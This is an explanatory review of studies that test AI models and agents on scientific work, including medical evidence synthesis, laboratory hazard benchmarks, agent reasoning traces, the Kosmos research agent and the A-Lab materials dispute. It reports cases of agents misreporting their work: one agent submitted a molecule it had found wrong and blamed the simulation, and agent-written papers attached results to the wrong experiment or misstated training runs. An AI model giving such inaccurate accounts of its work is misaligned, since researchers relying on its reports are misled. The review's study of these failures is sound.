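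The last three rows of the table show products that patients and doctors already use. At least one fact contradicted the review in 50.8% of conclusions from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, 56.3% from Google AI Overview and 59.0% from AI Mode. All three could have found the review online, so Jung infers in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that the failure probably lies in how the tools weigh and combine evidence. An analysis of 20 agent logs by Jung, Diniz and colleagues supports this. They found failures of synthesis, such as treating "very uncertain" evidence as firm, in 18 logs, and errors in finding or choosing sources in only six.

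These contradiction rates may be less serious than they sound. If an answer contains 20 facts and each has a 4% chance of contradicting the review, 56% of answers will contain at least one contradiction. This does not mean that half of all answers are wrong overall, although one reversed treatment effect can still hurt a patient. The omissions are harder to discount. Even OpenEvidence covered only about half of the facts that the experts considered important enough for their conclusion, and the two Google products covered less.

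The benchmark's scores are also uncertain. For precision, two doctors who labelled the same facts agreed on only 69% of them, and the AI judge agreed with each doctor about as often. A true statement that does not appear in the review lowers the score, just as an invented one does. Submitting the experts' conclusion as the answer earns an F1 of 0.95. A second team of experts writing a conclusion independently would surely score lower, but nobody has measured by how much. The benchmark is thus more convincing as evidence that answers are incomplete, and that some contradict the review, than as a measure of how far models are from human performance.

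### Hazards in the laboratory

If an answer about laboratory work leaves something out, the person relying on it can be injured. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) tested 19 models on safety in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of which include an image, and 404 realistic scenarios, which are the basis for 3,128 open tasks. In some of these tasks the model must list the hazards in a scenario, and in others it must predict what would follow from a particular unsafe action.

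| Task | Best model | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | GPT-4o | 86.55% |
| Multiple choice with an image | GPT-4o | 84.96% |
| Predicting consequences | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.85% |
| Identifying hazards | GPT-4o-mini | 67.85% |

Models were much better at choosing the safe option from a list than at identifying hazards themselves. In a scenario where students heat flammable solvents in open containers, GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned fire but left out burns from hot liquid and the effects of breathing the vapour. Across all the models, coverage averaged 70% for the most common hazards but 53% for hazards from improper use of equipment. Models also did worse on chemistry scenarios than on biology or physics ones.

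Some of the errors were confident false claims. In a multiple-choice question about toxicity, GPT-4o concluded that two chemicals must strengthen each other's effects because both harm the liver, but the effects only add up. According to Zhou and colleagues, misplaced priorities caused more wrong answers than such claims did. In those cases, the model had the relevant facts but ranked the wrong danger first.

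GPT-4o-mini's top score for identifying hazards came partly from writing longer lists, which had more chances to match the answer key. When every model had to name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o overtook it. A longer list might help a chemist until the serious hazards get lost among trivial ones, but a test of coverage cannot detect when that happens. GPT-4o also helped to write the questions, which experts then checked, so its high multiple-choice scores may slightly overstate its ability.

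Zhou and colleagues tested several remedies. ChemCrow, an agent that adds chemistry tools to a language model, slightly improved results on the scenarios but slightly lowered them on text-only multiple-choice questions. Giving models retrieved safety documents mostly lowered their scores, even for the strongest ones. The researchers suspect that general advice distracted the models from the details of the case. Training a small model on part of the benchmark worked better, raising its scores by 5 to 10 percentage points and bringing it close to the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at identifying hazards. Some of that gain may reflect practice with the format, since the test questions were of the same type as the training questions. All these models are now old, and their exact scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

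### From multiple choice to a robot's view

A laboratory robot has to spot hazards in its camera images and then change its plan. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on images of 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, taken by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions about the images, identify the dangers in their own words and write a safe plan, which in the most dangerous cases meant declining the task.

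The models in the main results averaged 70.8% on the multiple-choice questions and 38.8 on the open tasks. LABSHIELD gives the difference as 32.0%, but it is 32.0 percentage points, or about 45% of the multiple-choice score. The two scores also measure different things, so a lower open score does not necessarily mean worse performance. The open score averages ten measures, including how closely a model's list of hazards overlaps with the experts' list and how highly GPT-4o rates the model's plan.

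Most of the fall in the models' scores appears to be real. Trained human annotators dropped only from 92.0 to 87.3 under the same scoring, although their training may have made them familiar with the categories used in it. Multiple-choice scores also predicted performance on the open tasks poorly. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 73.2% on multiple choice, but on the open tasks GPT-4o scored 41.7 and Claude 51.2.

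The most worrying errors came in tasks with moderate or high risk. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on these tasks, underestimated the danger in 22.9% of them, compared with 5.5% for the human annotators. Part of the problem was visual perception. The models gave little attention to transparent glassware, a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory, and sharper images improved their results.

Sun and colleagues also found that an AI judge could be too generous. GPT-4o's plans scored 78.4 when another copy of GPT-4o rated how workable and safe they were, but only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans. A plan can differ from the experts' version and still be safe, so the plans' actual quality is probably between the two figures. Human annotators scored 88.4 and 85.4 on the same two measures.

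### Better results on single papers

Models do far better when someone gives them a paper and asks specific questions about it. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 24 research papers on whether a virus related to one that causes tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. The models filled in a long questionnaire about each paper. Three experts from a panel of seven independently answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge.

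The team then added each model to the group of experts as an extra member and checked whether agreement within the group fell. Adding GPT-5 or the much cheaper GPT-5 Nano did not detectably reduce agreement. Two Gemini models performed similarly on most tasks but were too lenient on a central one. They often judged that a paper met a criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer when the experts did not. Hallucinations were rare in all four models, though more frequent in the two smaller ones.

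This is good evidence that models can help with the laborious part of a literature review. It is weaker evidence that their answers are correct, because the experts often disagreed among themselves, and a model can agree with members of a divided panel without being right. At least two of the three experts chose the same answer in 92% of multiple-choice cases, but with three people and a handful of options, some matches will occur by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kokkas and colleagues judged alpha unsuitable for such small groups and designed their own measures.

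The models were persistently weak at judging a study's methods and noticing when a paper contradicts itself, which both require questioning the text as well as reporting it. The contrast with SciConBench fits this pattern, because people in the questionnaire study chose the papers and divided the job into small questions, leaving the models little evidence to find or weigh. A laboratory could similarly use a model to extract information and have its scientists judge the methods.

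### What an answer key leaves out

Even well-made hazard questions prompt the model to look for danger by asking what could go wrong. A research agent planning an experiment may receive no such prompt, and the tests don't show whether it would raise the same hazards unasked. Confidence tests have a similar weakness because they require a number for every answer, whereas research reports express confidence through wording. A model that gives a sensible 60% when asked may still write "our results demonstrate" in a report.

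Many tests also supply the right documents, which removes much of the work. To measure the effect, Sánchez ran the same questions twice, once with only the relevant files and once with the whole folder. Across the six models, accuracy ranged from 83% to 89% with only the relevant files and from 68% to 81% with the whole folder. The models also made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls when given the whole folder. After two faulty questions were removed, however, the drop in accuracy was clearly larger than chance for only two of the models. A drop is plausible, but a test with 41 questions is too small to measure its size precisely.

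The answer key can also be wrong. In the same test, the key for one question required a detail that the question didn't ask for. Models from three companies included it anyway and got credit for some of their answers, while models from the other three scored zero. The grader gave identical results every time it ran, so repeating the test would not have exposed the fault, and a person had to read the answers to find it.

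Synthesis statements, which go beyond any single source, have no answer key. An agent's high score on questions with known answers makes such a statement somewhat more believable, but it cannot show whether the agent ran the analysis it describes, or whether it left out a contradictory result.

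## Records of how agents reach their conclusions

An agent's trace can show that it ignored half of its own results before reaching the right answer, which can't be seen from the answer alone. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, using three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) and two agent designs. They scored the answers and then analysed the reasoning in about 620 traces.

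In four of the domains, the agent mostly carries out a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating a microscope. In a fifth, it plans how to synthesize a molecule, which requires searching through many possible routes. In the other three, it has to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the layout of an electrical circuit, or the ions (electrically charged atoms or molecules) in an unknown solution.

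### Identifying the ions in a solution

The ion task takes place in a simulated laboratory, where the agent can add reagents, filter off solids, measure acidity and hold the sample in a flame. The amount of sample is limited, so a wasted test leaves less for the others. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has fifteen or more, some of which react alike. In the better of the two designs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of the easiest problems and 28% of the hardest, while GPT-4o never got above 6% in either design.

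If an agent guesses that the solution contains calcium, that guess is a *hypothesis*. Holding a drop in a flame is a *test*, and the green flame is *evidence*. The agent's reading of the result, that green suggests copper or barium, is a *judgment*. If the agent then changes its hypothesis from calcium to copper, the link from the old hypothesis to the new one is an *update*. A *commitment* is a conclusion that the agent settles on without enough support and does not reopen.

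Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps first and then the links between them, such as which test addressed which hypothesis. The team then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. For example, the agent ignored the green flame if nothing links it to a later step, and did not test the copper hypothesis if no test links to it. Checking whether the solution is blue, as copper solutions usually are, would be a second, independent test for copper.

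| Pattern in the trace | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis ever updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A hypothesis revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

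One agent requested a list of molecules with the right chemical formula and received 20, including the correct one, but it guessed structures one by one instead of using the list. Another agent noticed that its proposed molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. It concluded that the molecule was wrong, then submitted it anyway and attributed the mismatch to the simulation.

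### How much the percentages show

The 68% figure sounds worse than it is, because a trace counts if it contains a single unused result, and longer runs have more chances to contain one. Claude, the best performer, made the most tool calls, which may be why it has the highest rate. The labelling rules also count every tool output as evidence, even a routine message that a file has been saved. Consistent with this, unused evidence was most common in the procedural domains (82% of traces) and least common in the three domains that involve finding something hidden (60%).

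Missing links could inflate the figures further. The labelling model had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure about, and it read the traces in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed evidence that an agent used much later. Three experts reviewed its labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels. But they appear to have marked existing labels as right or wrong, which is a weaker test for missing links.

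An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to change it, so some of the 71% of traces without an update may reflect good reasoning. The 26% is a share of all traces, not just those in which the evidence contradicted a hypothesis. Claude left contradictions unresolved in 23% of its traces and revised a hypothesis in 41%, but the paper is inconsistent about the revision rate, which a summary in its appendix gives as 4%.

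Human labels, as well as AI labels, support the main finding. Two experts marked faults by hand in 773 traces from Claude and GPT-4o. The most common fault, marked 1,465 times, was repeating tool calls without taking in new information. It is fair to conclude that these agents often failed to use what they found, though the exact rates are uncertain.

### Why a different agent design helped little

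Ríos-García and colleagues built a statistical model to find out what best predicts an agent's success. Of the variance in success that it explained, the agent's design, or scaffold, accounted for only 1.5%, and the domain and difficulty level for 30.1%. The paper's abstract attributes the largest share, 41.4%, to the base model, the language model inside the agent, but the body attributes it to reasoning ability, which the team estimated from 20 to 29 multiple-choice questions per domain. An appendix gives 45.2% for the base model's knowledge and reasoning ability together. Either way, the choice of base model mattered far more than the choice between these two designs.

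That is not very surprising, because the two designs were similar. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text, while in the other design it makes tool calls through a structured interface. Both gave the model the same tools and simply added each result to the conversation. Neither had a separate planner, a critic or a long-term memory, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about more elaborate designs.

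Even a change of format sometimes made a large difference. On the task of modeling a catalyst's surface, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% with ReAct and 100% with the structured interface. Badly formatted responses affected 41% of its traces, and the researchers did not try to repair them. Such cases are not visible in an average over all models and tasks.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that elaborate designs will not solve the problem either, because a critic inside the agent can only choose among ideas that the base model already produces, and a search tool cannot find laboratory know-how that nobody has written down. Two of these researchers also worked on the trace study, so the papers are not independent.

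Some evidence points the other way. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit model of causes and effects and revises it as experimental results come in. The agent outperformed the comparison agents in all three domains tested. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) had agents register each hypothesis, attach evidence to it and mark it as supported or refuted. More capable models reached verdicts on their hypotheses. In one run with another model, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of them. The study had only three runs per model, but the pattern suggests that a better design helps most when the model is capable enough to use it.

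### Starting from a successful run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested a more extreme form of help, in which they copied steps from an earlier successful run into a new one and let the agent continue from there. The software repeated each copied tool call, so the agent started from a real intermediate state. One or two copied steps raised the success rate when the task was to train a program that predicts the properties of materials. In tasks on ion identification, molecular structures and synthesis planning, success rose only when the agent received all but the last one or two steps.

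The ion task suggests why. A good run and a bad run may both begin by measuring acidity and trying a common reagent. The hard part is using each result to choose the next test. A nearly complete successful run has probably already done the tests that separate the candidates, so little remains except to name the ions. The improvement therefore does not show that the agent reasoned better.

Copying most of a failed run lowered success, to 12% or less in the ion and molecular structure tasks, so the agents rarely recovered from a mistaken line of reasoning. A scientist who suspects that an agent has gone wrong may do better to start a new run than to ask it to continue.

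### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have since surpassed all three models in the study, and the experiment is not known to have been repeated on current ones. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* notes that it is not yet clear how reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, will perform on the benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B is in fact a reasoning model, but its formatting faults make it a poor test.

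The most encouraging result comes from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests whether models adjust probabilities correctly, according to Bayes' rule, as experimental results arrive. Suppose barium and calcium are equally likely, and a test gives a certain result 90% of the time with barium and 30% with calcium. After that result, the probability of barium should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. Models that answered without reasoning violated the rule, but modern reasoning models calculated such probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results.

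This is strong evidence that newer models can revise a belief correctly when the task calls for it, but weaker evidence that they will do so unprompted in the middle of a long investigation. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents gathered data and proposed explanations as they went. Qwen-32B explicitly repeated the same hypothesis in up to 44% of traces. Llama-70B did so less often, and neither model is among today's leading ones.

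### Right answers with wrong explanations

Agents may also reach a correct result from their evidence but explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave agents a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One good way to tell them apart was already known: a larger share of a muon's light arrives in the first nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The subject is physics, but the example is useful because anyone can check an agent's explanation against the agent's own data.

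There were 28 runs, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. Eulig counted the runs in which the agent's result held up but its explanation contradicted its data or was broader than the data supported.

| Instructions to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| An open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| A five-step procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The known good measure, with its formula | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
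| Background containing a false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The three Claude agents with the open question all made the same mistake. They measured how much of the light arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's own duration. At 10 metres, this was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. But in a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data gave 17% for electrons and 37% for muons. Electron events contain about eight times as much light, so they are more likely to include a few late arrivals. Even one late arrival lengthens the event's duration, so that most of the light falls within its first quarter.

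The agents' measure separated the particles at 10 metres, so a test at that distance would have confirmed it. At 25 metres, the measure gave 51% for both. Someone who believed the explanation would have had no reason to expect this failure.

All five Claude agents rejected the false claim in the background text because their data contradicted it. One of them then defended its own choice of measure by claiming that muon light has a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, although its data showed 6.7 at 10 metres. An agent that rejects someone else's false claim can evidently still fail to check its own claims as carefully. This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

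Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to make a prediction about conditions that the agent did not use to support it, and then testing that prediction. This exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. Recalculating the known good measure exposed the other three, but this check works only when a good measure is already known. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, and did all the classifying alone, so the checks' success rate on new cases is uncertain. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, but the problem occurred in more than one company's models.

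### Numbers from the wrong experiment

A report can also misstate what an agent did even when the experiments ran properly. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agent-written papers were real results attached to the wrong experiment. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 published studies in fields such as computational chemistry and materials science. The agents included recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.

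Of the 256 numbers that the team labelled by hand, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the rest, 158 matched the right result in the agent's files, 47 came from the wrong source and six appeared nowhere in the files. The wrong-source numbers were therefore 47 of the 53 unsupported ones, or about four in five after adjusting for how the team chose its sample. The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from another paper.

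Some of the mix-ups would badly mislead a reader. One paper reported a success measure of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the value for the older method used for comparison. Another gave 1.57 as the overhead of a computation, but the only match in the files was the time a step took, 1.57 seconds. Descriptions of the work could also be wrong, as when one paper claimed 400 rounds of training but the log showed 320.

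The benchmark's own AI judge had examined each of the 135 papers four times, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed all 540 judgments. Only 21 papers passed the judge's integrity check. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code but only 1% of the checks for results written directly into the code, which looks more like careless reporting than cheating.

Newer models did not all do better. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, compared with four of Opus 5.5's and none of Fable 5's. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which raises a concern about favouritism. When Opus 5.5 judged a sample of 30 papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra passed six. But both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest, so favouritism is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

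Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that traces numbers in a paper to their source. It looks for each number in the agent's result files and compares the words around it in the paper with its label in the file. It then repeats the search with slightly altered numbers to rule out a match by chance. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were correctly sourced, but it approved only about a third of all correctly sourced numbers. Given the same evidence, Opus 5.5 approved 95% of the correctly sourced numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source.

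These errors may be easier to prevent than to detect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that most of them would disappear if software inserted each value directly from the result files instead of agents retyping it.

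## Expert checks of complete discovery reports

An agent can copy every number correctly and still draw a false conclusion. Specialists have to test each claim in a finished report against the data and the literature to find out how often the report is right. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe such a check of Kosmos, a research agent that the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025.

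A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and it works alone for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and others searching for papers. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which the developers call a world model, and uses this record to choose the next tasks. In an average run, Kosmos executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then writes three or four reports, in which each statement has a citation to either a paper or the code behind it.

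### Judging 102 statements

The developers extracted 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists had the report and the dataset but not the code or the cited papers, which was sensible because someone who starts from flawed code may repeat the flaw. They wrote their own analyses to check statements about the data, searched for evidence themselves to check statements about the literature, and judged whether synthesis statements were reasonable inferences from the findings.

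Overall, the expert checks supported 79.4% of the statements. The published percentages fit the counts in this table. The table also gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which show how much the figures could vary by chance.

| Kind of statement | Supported | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
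| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The sample included only 19 synthesis statements, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. They seem less reliable than the others, since a gap this large would appear in only about 2% of samples if every kind of statement were equally accurate. But these calculations treat the statements as independent. Statements from the same report share data and assumptions, so the real uncertainty is greater.

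One rejected synthesis statement came from a study in which cooling protected the brains of mice from injury. Kosmos compared the share of a certain type of fat in the brains of three groups of mice and found 31.0% in the cooled mice, 30.0% in mice kept warm and 30.6% in untreated mice. Kosmos called the shift "modest yet coherent" and concluded that it pointed to a way of adapting to cold. The scientist who judged this statement did not dispute the numbers but doubted that such a small difference mattered, especially since the untreated mice fell in the middle.

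By contrast, an error in the data analysis undermined a claim that the same type of fat was strongly linked to another substance in the warm mice. The evaluator found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the animals. With the right values, the link was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

The 57.9% figure overstates how reliable Kosmos's synthesis statements are, because evaluators were instructed to assume that the findings behind each statement were correct and so judged only the last step of the reasoning. If a synthesis statement rests on one data analysis, and errors in the two are independent, the chance that both are correct is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%. With two analyses, the chance is about 42%. The instructions were also lenient on literature statements, which evaluators could count as supported if some parts had support and the evidence on others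 was unclear.

The evaluators' independence is another concern. The paper's abstract describes them as independent, but its contributions list credits ten co-authors, one of them at Edison, with evaluating Kosmos's output. The developers also reviewed cases the evaluators had marked "unsure", reworded unclear statements and asked for a definite verdict. Some statements may therefore have received a verdict even though an ordinary reader would have found their original wording too vague to test.

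Even if the figures are right, readers still have many errors to find. A typical account of one discovery contains about 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy about five of them will be wrong. A run that produces three or four accounts will contain 15 to 20 wrong claims. The links to code and papers help a reader check any one claim, but they do not show which claims need checking. The wording does not show this either, since evaluators noted that Kosmos tends to make "excessively strong claims". Mitchener and colleagues suspect that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically important ones.

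### Findings that experts confirmed

Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries from runs with academic groups. Three reproduce results that the groups had already reached but that Kosmos did not look up, and the other four add something new. The groups estimated that a full run did work that would have taken them about six months, but a run saves that time only if its findings are sound.

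The best reproductions are impressive. In the study of brain cooling, Kosmos reached the same main conclusion as the original researchers, that cooling changes how the brain recycles the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its top 15 substances matched theirs. With data on solar cells, Kosmos found that humidity during heating was the most important influence on efficiency, as the original team had. Kosmos also noticed that the cells' electrical current fell steadily as the amount of solvent vapour in the air rose, which the team had not reported but found when they checked.

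Another run looked for proteins that affect scarring of the heart muscle. It used a method that treats inherited gene variants as a natural experiment, since people receive them roughly at random. Kosmos and the human analysts each identified 32 proteins, and 31 were the same. Both ranked the protein SOD2 as the most important. The agreement is strong evidence that Kosmos can carry out a difficult analysis correctly, although the scientists had told it which methods and software to use.

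Kosmos's explanation was much weaker than its result. It proposed that a gene variant affects SOD2 by disrupting the site where a particular small RNA molecule attaches, but current databases predict no such site at that position. As with the simulated light detector that Eulig studied, the main result could be sound even though the explanation was not.

In an analysis of type 2 diabetes, Kosmos also made a weakly supported claim that a protective variant works partly through ATF3, a protein that switches genes on and off. The supporting result had a p-value of 0.042, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 4% of the time. But Kosmos had searched several databases for any of 12 such proteins, and the match involved only two of five genes. A search that wide can easily produce one result below 0.05 by chance. Other evidence does support a role for one of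 the two genes, SSR1, so the proposed mechanism is more doubtful than the gene's involvement.

Kosmos compared nerve cells from five species and recovered the main patterns that human researchers had described. However, some of its fitted curves were nonsensical, with a centre far below any observed value. The researchers left these cases out when they compared its estimates with their own, so the correlations they report (0.77 for the number of connection points and 0.46 for the number of connected partners) do not reflect some of its worst errors.

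The most original finding concerns ageing in a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Proteins called flippases keep a fatty molecule on the inner side of a cell's membrane. If the molecule appears on the outside, the brain's immune cells may treat it as a signal to eat the cell. Kosmos found that flippase genes became less active with age in vulnerable mouse neurons, while genes involved in eating cells became more active in the immune cells. The researchers who collected the data had not noticed this pattern.

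A second group's mouse data showed the same pattern, though the changes were smaller. Data from people with Alzheimer's supported it in four of five attempts. These tests are a much better check than rerunning the original analysis, but Edison's own data analysis agent ran them, and its instructions included the hypothesis. The data also cover only gene activity, so laboratory experiments are needed to test whether the signal appears on the neurons and whether immune cells then eat them.

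These discoveries cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because the developers chose which ones to present. People had also shaped the runs. In three of the seven projects, earlier runs with differently prepared data had led to different results. The instructions for the solar cell project warned Kosmos about a calculation it had previously got wrong. A laboratory using Kosmos on a new problem would not know in advance which warnings to give.

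### An outside audit in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced from public data on how cells and tumours respond to radiation. Neither researcher works for Edison. They reconstructed each analysis and checked whether randomly chosen genes would have done as well.

This comparison matters because a pattern that looks impressive may be common. Suppose Kosmos identifies five genes whose activity predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. The activity of many genes rises and falls together, so many other sets of five might predict the response too. The auditors therefore tested Kosmos's existing claims against a null model, drawing thousands of random genes, or sets of genes, and repeating the calculation with each. If 30% of random sets match or beat the original result, the genes Kosmos identified are not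 unusually predictive.

| Claim by Kosmos | Data | Result | Random genes or sets that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA damage genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses a group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates a group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
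| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613 | 1.66% |
| The same twelve genes | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

Nusrat and Nusrat judge the p53 claim false, the claim about OGT and CDO1 half supported, and the prostate cancer claim ambiguous. Some of these verdicts are firmer than the evidence justifies.

The p53 protein helps coordinate a cell's response to damaged DNA. Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA damage genes before radiation would show a stronger p53 response after it. In the four cell lines, the relationship was weak and, if anything, ran the other way. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but four cell lines are too few to refute it. They used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the cell lines, and four lines have just 24 possible orders. In 18 of those, or 75%, the correlation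 is at least 0.40 in either direction. Almost exactly the same share of the 10,000 random gene sets had a correlation at least that strong.

Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance in 2 of the 24 possible orders, or 8.3% of the time, so no result from four cell lines could have passed the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. The hypothesis is unsupported, though it may still be true. The audit exposes a serious fault in Kosmos, which presented a general claim about cells from data that could not have established it.

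The support for CDO1 is weaker than it looks for a different reason, which is that Kosmos named the gene after analysing the same 16 cell lines used to test it. Only 39 in 10,000 random genes had a correlation as strong, but at that rate nearly 80 of the roughly 20,000 human genes would do as well as CDO1. If Kosmos searched through many genes and reported one of the best, a high correlation would be unsurprising. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that it may also have used what the literature says about the gene's role in metabolism, which would make luck a less likely explanation. A test on new cell lines could settle whether the correlation was luck.

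For prostate cancer, Kosmos proposed that the average activity of 12 genes predicts how soon the disease returns after treatment. This score stood out from random gene sets on one of the two measures in the table but not on the other. The *concordance index* is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher score relapses first. Guessing gives 0.5, and the score reached 0.613, better than all but 1.66% of random sets. The *hazard ratio* shows how much the risk of relapse rises with each one-point increase in the score. The ratio of 2.46 looks large and has a p-value of 0.007 on a standard test, but more than a third of random sets had a ratio at least as far from 1. Random sets often include genes linked to cell growth, which help predict the course of many cancers. Without the comparison, a reader could easily have taken the low p-value as proof that these 12 genes were special.

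The concordance index is probably the fairer measure. A hazard ratio depends on the scale of the score, so a gene set whose average varies little between patients can have a large ratio without ranking them any better. The auditors used plain averages, which makes the ratios hard to compare. Their abstract concludes that the 12 genes do not capture a signal about patients' outlook, whereas their results section describes a genuine but modest signal, which fits the numbers better.

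Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that all the tests reused the data Kosmos had analysed. Such tests are better at rejecting weak claims than at confirming strong ones, because they can show that a pattern is too ordinary to mean much but not that an unusual pattern will appear in other cells or patients. The audit also covered only three hypotheses, too few to estimate how often Kosmos is wrong.

### The A-Lab and its new materials

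Chemistry has an older dispute over automated discovery. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Specialised machine-learning programs made its decisions, not a general language model, but the dispute raises the same question of how to check an automated claim.

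The A-Lab's targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. One program proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the powders and heated them. The A-Lab then shone X-rays on the product. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern helps identify the crystal. Software identified the likely compounds and used *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. The A-Lab counted an attempt as a success if the target seemed to make up more than half of the product.

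The refinement program was trained on eight X-ray patterns, all of the same compound. Szymanski and colleagues explain in their supplementary notes that the training rewarded reaching a close fit in few steps. The program did well on mixtures of two known compounds. But its task was to fit the crystal structures that the other software had proposed, and a good fit to one structure does not rule out another that fits as well or better.

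Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed all 43 compounds that the team said it had made, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. They found at least one of four kinds of error in 35 of the 36 compounds that the team had classed as full successes.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
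|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence shows the predicted order of the atoms, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The most common error concerns how atoms are arranged in a crystal. In an ordered crystal of two metals, the atoms alternate like the black and white squares of a chessboard, while in a disordered one they are scattered at random across the same positions. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets contained only ordered structures, because disorder is hard to calculate, so many of the "new" compounds were ordered versions of disordered materials that chemists already knew. To claim a discovery, the team would have had to show that the atoms in its product were ordered.

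X-rays often cannot show this. Tin and antimony, for example, scatter X-rays almost equally because they have almost the same number of electrons, so swapping them barely changes the pattern. One of the A-Lab's products contained both metals along with lead and oxygen. Leeman and colleagues could explain its pattern with two known compounds, one of them related to the pigment Naples yellow.

Leeman and colleagues think the underlying mistake was to look only for evidence that the target was present. Because so many materials are known, a chemist also has to check whether one of them, or a mixture, explains the pattern. The random gene sets in the radiation audit similarly test whether something ordinary would account for the result. Leeman and colleagues were themselves limited by having to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim that their alternative fits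 are definitive.

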